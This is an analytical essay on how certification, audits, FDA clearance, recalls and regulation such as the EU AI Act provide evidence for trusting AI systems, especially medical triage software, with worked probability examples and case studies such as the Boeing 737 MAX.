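The assessor usually sees only the developer's file about the test. The dishonest maker of the heart monitor got its certification mark by leaving the tests that went badly out of its file. An assessor with its own scans could rerun the test, which would be harder to cheat but would cost more.

If the file is satisfactory, the assessor issues a certificate that leaves out most of the file's detail. Software that flagged 99% of collapsed lungs gets the same certificate as software that barely passed with 90%. A careful reader can still learn which version the assessor approved and for what use. If the developer tested the software only on adults, for example, the certificate doesn't show how well it works on children.

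The mark on the product carries even less information. In the EU it is usually the letters CE, a manufacturer's declaration that the product meets the applicable EU rules. A four-digit number follows the letters if an outside certifier took part; otherwise the manufacturer assessed the product itself. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) work for Germany's accreditation body, which checks the certifiers. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, they warn that even a product that has gone through the required procedure may not meet every mandatory safety requirement.

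Certificates also go out of date as the developer releases new versions, the hospital buys new scanners and the mix of patients changes. Certifiers therefore set expiry dates, make follow-up visits and reassess systems after major changes. Under the EU AI Act, a certificate can last up to five years for AI in regulated products and four years for other systems. A "substantial modification" also requires a new assessment, but the developer is usually the first to judge whether a change is substantial.

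### How much a certificate should change a buyer's mind

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 AI systems, 600 (60%) are adequate. A fairly strict certifier passes 95% of the adequate systems (570) and 20% of the inadequate ones (80), so 570 of the 650 certified systems are adequate. A buyer who knows only that a system is certified should therefore put the chance that it is adequate at about 88%, up from 60%.

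A lax certifier also passes 95% of the 600 adequate systems, or 570, but it passes 60% of the 400 inadequate ones, or 240. Only about 70% of the 810 systems it certifies are adequate. Developers of adequate systems would notice no difference between the two certifiers, since each wrongly rejects 30 of those systems.

In general, if *a* is the share of systems that are adequate, *t* the share of adequate systems that pass and *f* the share of inadequate systems that pass, the chance that a certified system is adequate is

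*at* / [*at* + (1 − *a*)*f*].

With these numbers, a certificate's value depends mostly on *f*. The 88% would rise by only half a percentage point if the strict certifier stopped rejecting good systems altogether, but it would rise to 93% if the certifier halved *f* to 10%. When *f* is as high as *t*, good and bad systems pass equally often, so a certificate provides no evidence that a system is good.

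The chance that a certified system is adequate also depends on what share of systems were adequate to begin with. If only 20% were, a certificate from the strict certifier raises the chance to 54%. Buyers therefore have reason to be more cautious about certificates for a new kind of product that most developers still build badly, even if the certifier is just as careful.

Developers can also apply to one certifier after another until one approves their system. Suppose an inadequate system has a 20% chance of passing each of three strict certifiers, and each decides independently. Its chance of passing at least one is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. If every rejected developer tries all three, a certified system has only a 75% chance of being adequate, even though no certifier has lowered its standards. The AI Act tries to prevent this by requiring certifiers to tell one another about refusals.

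A certificate's age has a similar effect. If 5% of the adequate systems become inadequate each year and nobody repairs the inadequate ones, the share of the strict certifier's approved systems that are adequate falls from 88% to 71% in four years. By then, its certificate is about as reliable as a new one from the lax certifier.

### Why certifiers pass inadequate systems

Buyers rarely know *f* for a real certifier, because measuring it means rechecking products that have already passed. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that rechecked pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire and pay their own auditors. Under this usual arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates. When the researchers had the pollution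 measured again, the true figure was 59%. Even if every violation the auditors reported was real, they had passed 88% of the plants that broke the limit.

For about half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants later polluted less. Because these changes were made together, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the payment alone. But it is strong evidence that auditors who depend on their clients for work can be wrong most of the time.

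Under the AI Act, developers mostly remain their certifiers' clients. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, a developer that needs an outside certifier may generally choose any approved one. For biometric systems that the police or immigration authorities will use, a public authority does the assessment instead. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, also has the Commission pick the certifier for certain systems that the EU's AI Office supervises. That certifier acts on the Commission's behalf. The developer still pays it directly but cannot choose a different one.

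A certifier can also miss faults because it checks too little. The French company PIP made breast implants from cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel it had declared. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality system and visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008. It announced the visits in advance and never examined the implants or business records. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010.

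TÜV Rheinland's visits were audits. In an audit, somebody checks an organisation's practices against a set of criteria by reading documents, interviewing staff and sampling records. An audit can reveal things that a product test can't. For example, if an auditor had asked the heart monitor's maker for a list of every test it had run and compared the list with the file, the auditor would have noticed that some tests were missing from the file. But an audit that covers only procedures can miss a bad product, as happened at PIP.

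Jacobs and colleagues argue that AI needs both kinds of check. If a system keeps learning, or its behaviour is hard to predict, a single inspection of the product is inconclusive. The assessor also needs to know how the developer handles unexpected behaviour, and must return later to check that the developer follows its own procedures. For instance, a system can become more biased after release if it learns from decisions it has influenced.

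How much an auditor of AI can find out depends on access. An auditor who can only submit scans and read the scores can measure how often the triage software is wrong. The auditor needs the training data to find out whether the developer tested the software on the same scans used to train it, and needs the model itself to look for hidden weaknesses inside it. Under the AI Act, a certifier can see the training and test data and run its own tests, but it gets access to the model's inner settings only after other reasonable methods have failed.

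Vague standards make it easier to approve a weak product. The AI Act requires an "appropriate level of accuracy", and an assessor that wants to keep a client can probably persuade itself that 80% is appropriate. It couldn't do that if the standard required 90%. But with a precise standard, developers may work on meeting the required number and neglect everything else.

New York City law requires employers that use hiring software to publish the results of an independent bias audit from the past year. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often. If the software picks 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. But the law doesn't set a failing ratio. It also covers only software that plays a large enough part in the hiring decision, and employers judge that for themselves. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*,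 checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18. An outsider can't tell whether the other 373 were breaking the law or had no software that it covered.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX failed because important facts about its software did not reach the people who needed them. The software, which contributed to two crashes, followed fixed rules and used no machine learning, so opaque models played no part in its failure.

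The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, delegates much of the work to the manufacturer's own employees. Boeing paid these employees, but they were supposed to act for the FAA. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a US House committee report, describes a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of those who answered perceived possible undue pressure.

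The software, called MCAS, pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. In its early safety analysis, Boeing assumed that MCAS could move the horizontal stabiliser on the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. After flight tests, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, and some of the FAA officials involved never learned of the change. MCAS also relied on a single sensor, so one faulty reading could set it off. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond correctly within about four seconds. According to the House report, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and called the result catastrophic, but Boeing did not tell the FAA.

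The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. One crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on MCAS, the flight-control software involved. The FAA therefore had evidence that its certificate was no longer good, but did not withdraw it before the second crash. In 2021 Boeing admitted, in an agreement with prosecutors, that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

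Some people see the case as an example of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. The House report partly supports this reading, since it describes FAA managers overruling their own technical experts at Boeing's request. But the FAA also depended on Boeing for knowledge of the aircraft. Even officials with no wish to please Boeing could have approved MCAS if they believed it moved the stabiliser by only 0.6 degrees.

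Delegation doesn't always end this way. The FAA had delegated certification work for decades while American air travel became very safe. Delegation is more dangerous when the regulator no longer knows enough to notice that something is missing. The same could happen with triage software if a developer retrained the model after the assessment and described the change as minor.

### The EU AI Act as a certification system

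The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk. At the highest level, the Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and, since 2 December 2026, apps that make fake nude images of people without their consent. High-risk systems may go on the market only after an assessment. Limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, mainly have to tell people they are dealing with AI, and the Act adds almost no duties for systems at the lowest level. General-purpose models have separate rules.

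A system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a regulated product that needs an outside assessment under other EU law. Triage software usually falls into this group because it is a medical device. A system can also be high-risk because its use is on the Act's list, which includes sorting job applications and scoring exams. A developer can exempt a listed system by documenting that it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task.

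| Type of high-risk system | Example | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems on the list | Face recognition | The developer, if it fully applies recognised standards; otherwise an outside certifier | 2 December 2027 |
| Other uses on the list | Software that sorts job applications | The developer | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products and their safety components | Triage software | Usually an outside certifier | 2 August 2028 |

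For most uses on the list, the developer certifies itself. The value of *f* depends on how honest and competent the developer is and how much it fears a later inspection. Jacobs and colleagues add that this procedure requires only a single assessment of the developer's quality management, with no outside follow-up. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to these uses, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough certifiers.

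The original Act mostly borrowed its procedures for regulated products from older product laws. Jacobs and colleagues found that some products could therefore pass without anyone assessing the developer's quality management. The Commission's original proposal for amending the Act would have fixed this, but it would have let some products pass without anyone assessing the AI itself. The final amendment requires the certifier to assess the quality management and examine the technical documentation, and allows it to demand further tests.

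Another gap is that product law exempts most custom-made medical devices from outside assessment, even some that could kill a patient. The AI Act's definition of high-risk AI depends on that assessment, so it doesn't cover AI in these devices. Many of the older product laws were also written without AI in mind, so they don't address whether adding it makes a fairly safe product more dangerous.

The Act's requirements are broad, and harmonised standards are supposed to make them precise. These are European standards that the EU officially recognises, and authorities presume that a developer who follows one complies with the requirements it covers. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, says the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, and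 the others are still in development. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that this first standard covers a developer's quality management. The standard may make developers more careful, but it doesn't limit how many collapsed lungs the software may miss.

Partly because these standards are missing, the EU postponed the high-risk rules by 16 months for the listed uses and by a year for regulated products. The amendment also clarifies an exemption for systems already on the market. If a developer sells even one copy before the rules apply, it can keep selling that design without an AI Act assessment until it changes the design significantly. Triage software that goes on sale in July 2028 could stay outside these rules for years, although medical device law would still apply. The exemption gives developers a reason to launch early and then avoid major improvements. Systems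 meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The largest fines, for banned practices, are up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*). Fines are up to €15 million or 3% for breaking the rules for high-risk systems, and up to €7.5 million or 1% for giving certifiers or authorities misleading information. The maximum is the higher of the two figures for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized ones. The 2026 amendment extended the lower maximum to somewhat larger companies, except for banned practices.

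The lower maximum weakens deterrence. A developer with a turnover of €20 million can be fined at most €600,000 for breaking the high-risk rules. Mills cites a Commission estimate that compliance adds €23,850 to €40,400 to the cost of certain high-risk systems. If compliance costs €40,400, the maximum fine is enough to deter a self-interested developer from skipping it when the chance of detection is at least 7%. But if proper testing would cost €2 million, the fine alone would not deter the developer even if detection were certain. The authorities would then have to rely on their power to take the product off the market, and patients would have to rely on the courts.

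### Acceptable risk and trustworthiness

The Commission presents the Act as a way to ensure that Europeans can trust AI. Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt criticise this in *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence and the European Union AI Act* (2024). They argue that the Act conflates trustworthiness with acceptable risk, which they consider a simplistic idea of trust, and they accuse the EU of overselling what the law can do. After reviewing research on AI in the public sector, they conclude that the Act may not produce the trust it aims for, and that people may trust systems more or less than they should.

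They also see a strategic purpose in the talk of trustworthiness. Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues, in *On the Relationship Between Interpersonal Trust and Technological Reliability*, quote their view that the aim is to get people to use AI more and so realise its economic and social potential. A government with that aim could be satisfied with a mark that reassures people, whether or not the mark is good evidence. (Whether such marks do reassure people is a question for experiments.)

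Acceptable risk is different from trustworthiness. The two heart monitors carry the same risk, so if it is acceptable for one, it is acceptable for the other. But customers have good reason to trust the honest maker more, particularly when it releases its next model.

Estella (2023) goes further in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that it is "inconsequential" to speak of trust in AI systems. Writing about the Commission's original proposal, Estella defines trust as a belief that another person will honour a commitment, which requires at least two people. Trust also depends on how ready someone is to trust, as well as on whether the other party deserves it. Surveys find that many people distrust their governments and each other, and Estella asks why they should trust machines made by other people. If Estella is right, even an excellent law might not make people trust AI.

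The best reply is that the Act, besides setting a level of risk, requires developers to keep records, monitor their products after sale, report serious incidents and sign a declaration that they have met the requirements. Identifiable people make a commitment by signing, so there is someone to trust even on Estella's definition. Caltagirone and colleagues similarly want regulation to define trustworthy AI across the network of people around a system. The maker that hid its tests would have broken several of these duties even if the risk from its monitor was acceptable.

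Acceptable risk also matters in its own right, because a patient with systemic trust needs somebody to set limits on risk and check that they are met. The conflation is harmless if she takes a CE mark only as evidence about those limits, but it does harm if the mark leads her to think that somebody independent has judged the software trustworthy, when its developer may have completed the forms without outside review.

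The committees that write the standards largely decide which risks are acceptable. A company can pay engineers to attend their meetings for years, which few patient groups can afford, so industry can influence the rules before a regulator has inspected anything. The EU's Ombudsman has asked the European Commission how open and inclusive the process is. The Commission replied that it reviews each standard before officially recognising it. It can therefore reject a standard that is too weak, but only if its officials know enough about the subject, such as collapsed lungs, to recognise that a 90% threshold should have been 95%.

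## Medical AI: approval, monitoring and recall

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, must clear triage software for chest scans before the developer can sell it. The hospital can then test the software on its own scans, and a radiologist eventually reads every scan in the queue. If the software harms someone, the developer must report the harm and may have to recall the product. Few other uses of AI have as many safeguards. Patients don't see these safeguards, so they need to know what each one is evidence of.

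### Clearance

The FDA sorts devices by risk and has classed most AI devices as moderate risk. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), moderate-risk devices usually reach the market through a 510(k) notification. The developer has to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale by comparing the two products' intended use, technology and test results. Novel products of low or moderate risk can use the De Novo route. High-risk products need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence.

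*The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) counted 1,614 AI devices on the FDA's list in September 2026. Of these, 1,553 (96%) came through the 510(k) route, 40 through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval. Radiology devices make up 1,230 of the total, and none of the 1,614 uses generative AI. The true total is probably a little higher, because the FDA's *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List* leaves out new devices until the agency publishes a summary of its decision.

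FDA review can be quick. The agency received an application for Annalise Enterprise, triage software from the Australian company Harrison.ai, on 28 November 2025 and found the software substantially equivalent 95 days later.

A developer seeking 510(k) clearance can test its software on stored scans with known diagnoses instead of on new patients. Harrison.ai reported that its stroke triage software caught 89.2% of strokes on thin-slice CT scans and 85.7% on thick-slice scans, according to AuntMinnie's *Harrison.ai wins U.S. FDA clearance for acute infarct triage*. At those rates, it would miss about 11 strokes in 100 at a hospital that uses thin slices and 14 in 100 at one that uses thick slices. These figures don't measure whether patients get treatment sooner or recover better, which also depends on how fast staff respond to an alert.

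Few AI medical devices have public evidence that they improve patients' health. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and journals for every AI device the FDA had authorised by early December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices had links to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time, and researchers had evaluated only three on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Such a search misses unpublished work, and software can be useful without a trial to prove it. But if a patient takes clearance to mean that the software has made other patients healthier, the public evidence almost never supports that belief.

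Clearance reviews do find problems, though. Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA to let companies with an earlier clearance release some new radiology products, including triage software, without another review. The companies would have monitored the products themselves after sale. The RSNA, a society of radiologists, objected that the exemption would extend to entirely new designs. The FDA refused the petition on 1 April 2026. One reason, Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, was its experience with one type of computer-aided detection software. The FDA had put every application it eventually cleared over several years on hold, each time partly because of problems with the tests or their results. Many of those developers had won clearance before.

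The Coalition for Health AI, whose members include more than 200 health systems, also opposed the petition. It argued that FDA review filters out weak algorithms, as Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices* reports. The holds are decent evidence that reviewers find problems before patients do. But they don't show how many inadequate products still pass, and the value of a certificate depends most on that number.

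A patient can infer from clearance that someone outside the company examined its tests and found the software comparable to an existing product, but not that the existing product was good. If neither developer tested its software on scans from portable machines, both products may fail on those scans and still be equivalent.

### Planned changes and new policy

A developer that makes a significant change to a cleared device normally has to apply again. Since 2022, US law has allowed a predetermined change control plan, in which the developer describes what it expects to change and how it will test the result. If the plan for the triage software covers retraining on portable scans, the developer can retrain the model, run the agreed tests and release the new version without another application. *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care* (Kelly, 2026) notes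 that the developer should hold back a version that fails those tests, and that extending the software to a new group of patients may still require an application.

These plans let the FDA set conditions for versions that don't exist yet, but the developer runs the tests and decides whether the new version has passed. A patient can infer that the FDA accepted this kind of change, but it's possible that nobody at the FDA has seen the version now sorting her scan.

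In 2026 the FDA loosened its guidance on wellness products and on some software that advises clinicians, which the Congressional Research Service calls a "somewhat deregulatory approach", but it kept review in place for radiology software. In August the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate generative AI devices. AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices* describes a proposal to test such a device's competence on benchmarks, confirm the results in clinical use, and then monitor it in proportion to its risk. AI guidance is also among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

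### Hospital checks

The FDA judges a product once for the whole country, but the product's accuracy can vary between hospitals. Healthcare Brew (2025) cites a review which found that even AI programs that performed well before sale often do worse in varied clinical settings. A careful hospital therefore tests new software on its own scans before using it, and afterwards keeps comparing the software's results with radiologists' findings.

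A single hospital may see too few cases in a month to notice a modest decline in accuracy. Suppose it takes 2,000 chest scans a month and 20 of them show a collapsed lung. The developer says the software misses 10% of collapsed lungs, or two a month, but on this hospital's machines it misses 20%, or four a month on average. In about one month in five, the hospital would still see two misses or fewer and conclude that the software was performing as claimed. Over a year it would expect 48 misses instead of 24, which is hard to overlook. Twelve similar hospitals could find the problem in a month if they pooled their results. A monthly check therefore gives patients good reason to think the hospital would soon notice a large drop in accuracy, but much less reason to think it would soon notice a modest one.

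### The clinician as a safeguard

The American Medical Association advises that AI should not operate without oversight by a health professional. When AI triages scans, a radiologist still reads every scan eventually and can correct a missed diagnosis, but only after the patient has spent days waiting at the bottom of the queue.

Harrison.ai argued in its petition that radiologists would readily notice if a change made a product less safe. The FDA disagreed, Carey reports, because nobody may know a patient's true condition until the software has contributed to a misdiagnosis. On a screening mammogram, a doctor often can't tell a correct alarm from a false one without a biopsy.

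In *Beyond ‘Our product is trusted!’*, Strange gives other reasons to doubt this safeguard. Clinicians have to take responsibility for outputs they can't explain, and when short of time they may accept or reject those outputs without checking them properly. They may also lose the skills they need to judge when to step in. Strange borrows Reuben Binns's phrase "human-in-the-loophole" for a supervisor whose presence makes a system sound safe but who can't really supervise it. Strange offers no figures on how often this happens. Still, there is a tension in asking a radiologist to keep checking a decision that, on Nickel's account, the developer has invited her to hand over.

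*Trust in AI-assisted health systems and AI's trust in humans* (Sagona, Dai et al., 2025) cites the argument that American malpractice law protects doctors who follow standard care, which gives them a reason to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway. If following the AI becomes standard care, doctors who overrule it take the legal risk. They might then become less willing to overrule it just as hospitals come to depend on it more.

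A health service could also reduce supervision gradually. Suppose an AI issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, which limits the harm any one mistake could do.

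For the first 100 patients, the physician can stop a bad prescription before the patient receives it. For the next 400 she can correct it only afterwards, and after the 500th patient she will never see most of the mistakes. How safe this is depends on what she can learn from the early patients, and she can learn fairly little from 100. An AI that got 3% of prescriptions wrong would have about a 5% chance of getting through 100 patients without an error. An AI with a 0.6% error rate would have about the same chance of getting through 500. Both figures assume that the physician recognises every mistake.

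The weekly sample could also be slow to catch a problem. Suppose the service grew to 200 prescriptions a week, of which two were wrong, and the physician checked 20. She would find a mistake in about one week out of five, so on average about ten patients would receive a wrong prescription by the time she found one. Patients after the first 500 can't rely on the physician as earlier patients could. They have to trust the record of those first 500 and whoever decided that it was good enough.

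### Incident reports and recalls

Developers have to tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, and hospitals also have to report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. But these reports depend on someone suspecting the device. If a scan showing a collapsed lung goes unread for two days, the staff may blame a busy weekend rather than the device.

The FDA seems unsure how well it can monitor AI devices after they are sold. In September 2025 it asked the public how best to measure their real-world performance, and Congress later ordered it to report whether it needs new legal powers to do this. The FDA also cited the limits of monitoring as one reason for refusing Harrison.ai's petition, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*.

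When a fault is found, the developer may recall the product, which for software often means correcting it rather than withdrawing it. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, JAMA Health Forum, 2025) checked 950 FDA-cleared AI devices against the agency's recall database in November 2024. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) had been recalled, some of them several times, for a total of 182 recalls. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of these. More than half of the 182 were still unresolved when the study ended, including 20 that had been open for over three years.

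About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. That figure could be inflated, because many of the devices were only a few years old and hadn't had time for a late recall. But Lee and colleagues also made an estimate that allows for the devices' different ages, and the risk still seems to be highest at the start. They estimated that 3.4% of devices have their first recall within a year, another 3.1% over the next two years, and another 1.7% over the two years after that.

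Lee and colleagues also checked whether the FDA's public summary of each device reported any clinical validation, either on existing patient data or in a prospective trial. Devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). For example, if developers recalled 4% of the devices with reported validation, they would recall about 10% of those without it. Recalled devices with no reported validation averaged 3.4 recalls each, against 1.9 for those tested on existing data and 2.0 for those tested in a prospective trial, so on this measure prospective trials looked no better than tests on existing data.

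The link doesn't prove that skipping validation causes recalls. Publicly listed companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall, and Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push them to launch quickly. Listed companies may also sell more units, so more people can discover a fault. The study relied on public summaries, which may not mention every test, and it left out software fixes not labelled as recalls. The US health department told Healthcare Brew that it could not confirm the numbers.

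Even so, the findings make clearance a weaker basis for trust than it sounds. About 97% of the devices went a year without a recall, which is somewhat reassuring, although some of those may have undiscovered faults. The bigger problem is that people may assume that cleared software was tested on patients' cases, when many devices have no public record of such testing. Those devices also seem the most likely to need a recall. A hospital can at least read the summary before it buys, and ask the developer for evidence if the summary mentions none. Lee and colleagues suggest that the FDA could require prospective testing or issue clearances that lapse unless the developer supplies confirming data.

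### Trust as three testable promises

Kelly proposes a way for hospitals to ask for that evidence. Kelly uses "extrinsic trust" much as Jacovi and colleagues do, to mean trust based on how a model behaves rather than how it reasons. Kelly treats this trust as a contract with three promises.

| Promise | Evidence from the developer | Possible response if the promise fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Accuracy, and how well stated probabilities match outcomes | Recalibrate or retrain the model |
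| Scope and equity | The same measures for each group of patients | Recalibrate, or exclude a group from the stated use |
| Shift and uncertainty | Signs that the model becomes less confident on unfamiliar cases | Retrain on new data and verify again |

The hospital can also suspend the software if any of these promises is broken. Its governance staff and clinical safety officer would check the developer's evidence before the software goes into use, once a year after that, and whenever the software or the mix of patients changes.

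Reliability here is mostly a matter of calibration. If the triage software gives each of 100 scans a 90% chance of showing a collapsed lung, about 90 of them should show one. A common measure sorts the scans into bands by stated probability and averages the gaps between the stated and actual rates:

calibration error = Σ (*n_b* / *N*) × |stated rate − actual rate|,

where *n_b* is the number of scans in band *b* and *N* is the total. Suppose that only 70 of those 100 scans show a collapsed lung, while the software is exactly right about another 900 scans that it rates at 5%. The error is 0.1 × 0.20 + 0.9 × 0, or 2%. That looks excellent, although the software is badly overconfident about its most urgent cases. Kelly also asks for a diagram of the individual bands, which would expose the problem.

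The scope and equity promise addresses averages that hide poor performance in one group. Software that catches 92% of collapsed lungs overall might catch 95% on scans from fixed machines but only 65% on scans from portable ones, if fixed machines take 90% of the scans that show a collapsed lung. A hospital would need to see the two figures separately to know about the gap. Kelly admits that some groups are too small for a useful comparison.

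To detect shift and uncertainty, the hospital needs a measure that works before anyone knows the right answer. One such measure is the entropy of the software's prediction, which is 1 bit when the software gives a scan a 50% chance of showing a collapsed lung and 0.08 bits when it gives 99%. The hospital could send a scan straight to a radiologist whenever its entropy is higher than that of 95% of the scans in the original tests. Normally this would happen to about 5% of scans. If the share rose to 15%, something would have changed, perhaps the scanner. However, the software can be confidently wrong about an unfamiliar scan, and then the entropy stays low.

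Kelly illustrates the promises with PrISM, a prototype for screening mental health referrals, using data from 1,068 patients of a Danish online service. Its calibration error was 4.1%. As the input data became noisier, its uncertainty rose but its accuracy hardly changed, so this example can't show whether its warnings coincide with its mistakes.

Kelly's proposal improves on general talk of trustworthy AI because a hospital can find out when a promise has been broken. But there are few accepted thresholds, so each hospital has to choose its own, and it measures failure against the software's performance when it was first put into use. If the software caught 65% of collapsed lungs on portable machines then and still does, this comparison shows no failure, so the hospital has to reject that figure at the start. Kelly's contract also doesn't cover legal liability, so it gives patients harmed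 by the software no new legal claim.

### Hospitals that deserve distrust

A model can also work as claimed but be designed for the wrong task. Sagona and colleagues describe a widely used American tool that predicted patients' healthcare costs to decide who needed extra help. Less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the tool gave sicker Black patients the same scores as healthier white ones, and more accurate cost predictions would not have fixed this.

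*Why we should talk about institutional (dis)trustworthiness and medical machine learning* (De Proost and Pozzi, 2024) argues that when Black patients distrust such tools, it is better to ask whether the institutions deserve distrust than to ask, as people often do, how to persuade the patients. The paper starts from Katherine Hawley's view that distrusting someone means believing they have a commitment but not relying on them to keep it. Hawley meant this for individuals and saw no need to separate trust from reliance for institutions. De Proost and Pozzi extend her view to hospitals, with two changes. People can distrust a hospital while relying on it, because they may have nowhere else to go. They can also distrust a hospital that has made no commitment to treat them fairly, if it ought to have made one.

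De Proost and Pozzi's main example is NarxCare, American software that scores patients' risk of misusing opioids. Doctors may believe the score over a patient's own account of her pain. She has no effective way to find out what raised her score or to clear her record, and she may still need treatment from the same hospital. De Proost and Pozzi call this institutional opacity, Havi Carel and Ian James Kidd's term for the way large, complex institutions become hard to understand and assess. The software adds to the opacity that hierarchy and jargon already create. Explaining the algorithm would therefore only partly help, because the patient also needs somebody with the authority to correct the score.

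The argument moves a little quickly from patients' reasons for distrust to whether the institution deserves it. A patient might depend on the only hospital in her town and distrust it because of how it treated her mother, even though the hospital has since changed. Her distrust would be understandable and would fit the first of the two conditions, but the hospital might now be trustworthy. Showing that it isn't would require evidence about its present conduct, such as how often it corrects wrong scores and for whom. The lack of redress in the NarxCare case is evidence of this kind.

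De Proost and Pozzi argue that distrust can protect people from further harm, so hospitals shouldn't try to cure it. They want hospitals to acknowledge past injustice first, and then adapt their practices to the patients they actually serve. A patient can therefore have equally good reasons to believe the FDA's findings about a product and to distrust the hospital that uses it.

### Trust that regulation can't complete

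Strange argues that trust in medical AI needs continual negotiation among patients, clinicians, developers and the wider public, because the technology and people's interests keep changing. On this view, a developer cannot obtain trust and then declare its product trusted. Strange compares this trust to Jacques Derrida's idea of a "democracy to come", which stays democratic only as long as people can keep contesting it. Strange counts the EU AI Act among the efforts to establish a basis for trust, and thinks such efforts go wrong when they assume that regulation or persuasion can secure it permanently.

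Regulators could fairly reply that much of their work is already continuous, since certificates expire, developers file incident reports, and recalls can follow years after clearance. Strange has a stronger case about who takes part, because the FDA, the developer and the hospital make nearly all the decisions about triage software and consider the patient mostly as someone it might harm. Strange says developers are often sceptical of involving the public in design, though the evidence for this is anecdotal. Hospitals may also find it hard to drop a product once their other systems depend on it, so objections raised after the purchase may come too late.

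Strange recommends Coactive Design instead of persuasion. In this model, people can observe what a system is doing, predict what it will do and direct it. For example, a radiologist might see which signs the triage software looks for, know which kinds of scan it tends to rank low, and tell it to take a patient's recent surgery into account. This would make her a better safeguard than if she could only click "approve".

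It is less clear what a patient would negotiate. Someone with a collapsed lung wants a doctor to read her scan, and part of the appeal of systemic trust is that she doesn't have to negotiate anything first. Patient associations could take part on her behalf, as Strange suggests, by questioning the hospital before it buys the software and again when the developer changes it. She would then have to trust the association too, though it at least exists to represent patients.

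## General-purpose AI models: what binds their developers

A woman with high blood pressure asks a chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen for her back pain. Ibuprofen is risky with some blood-pressure tablets, so a wrong answer could harm her. A regulator might well treat software sold only to check drug combinations as a medical device. But her chatbot runs on a general-purpose model, which can be used for many tasks, and probably no regulator has reviewed how well it answers questions like hers.

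She can still have some systemic trust in the chatbot because its developer faces several constraints. How much these should reassure her depends partly on who can remove them. A company can drop a promise it made to itself as soon as the promise becomes expensive, which it can't do with a statute.

| Constraint | Example | Who can lift it | What a breach can cost the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
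| Statute | The EU AI Act | A legislature, or a court that strikes the law down | Fines and orders |
| A regulator's existing powers | Action against deceptive claims | The regulator, by dropping the case | An order, then fines for disobeying it |
| Contract | A chatbot's terms of use | Often the developer alone, by giving notice | Damages, usually capped |
| A company's own promise | A policy on when to pause training | The company | Reputation, and legal trouble if the promise misled people |

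### What the statutes require

Under the EU AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build products on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Some open models are exempt from the first two duties. The Act adds heavier duties for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce any large-scale risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. They must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold.

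These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine developers for breaking them until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, so it has to show another way that it complies.

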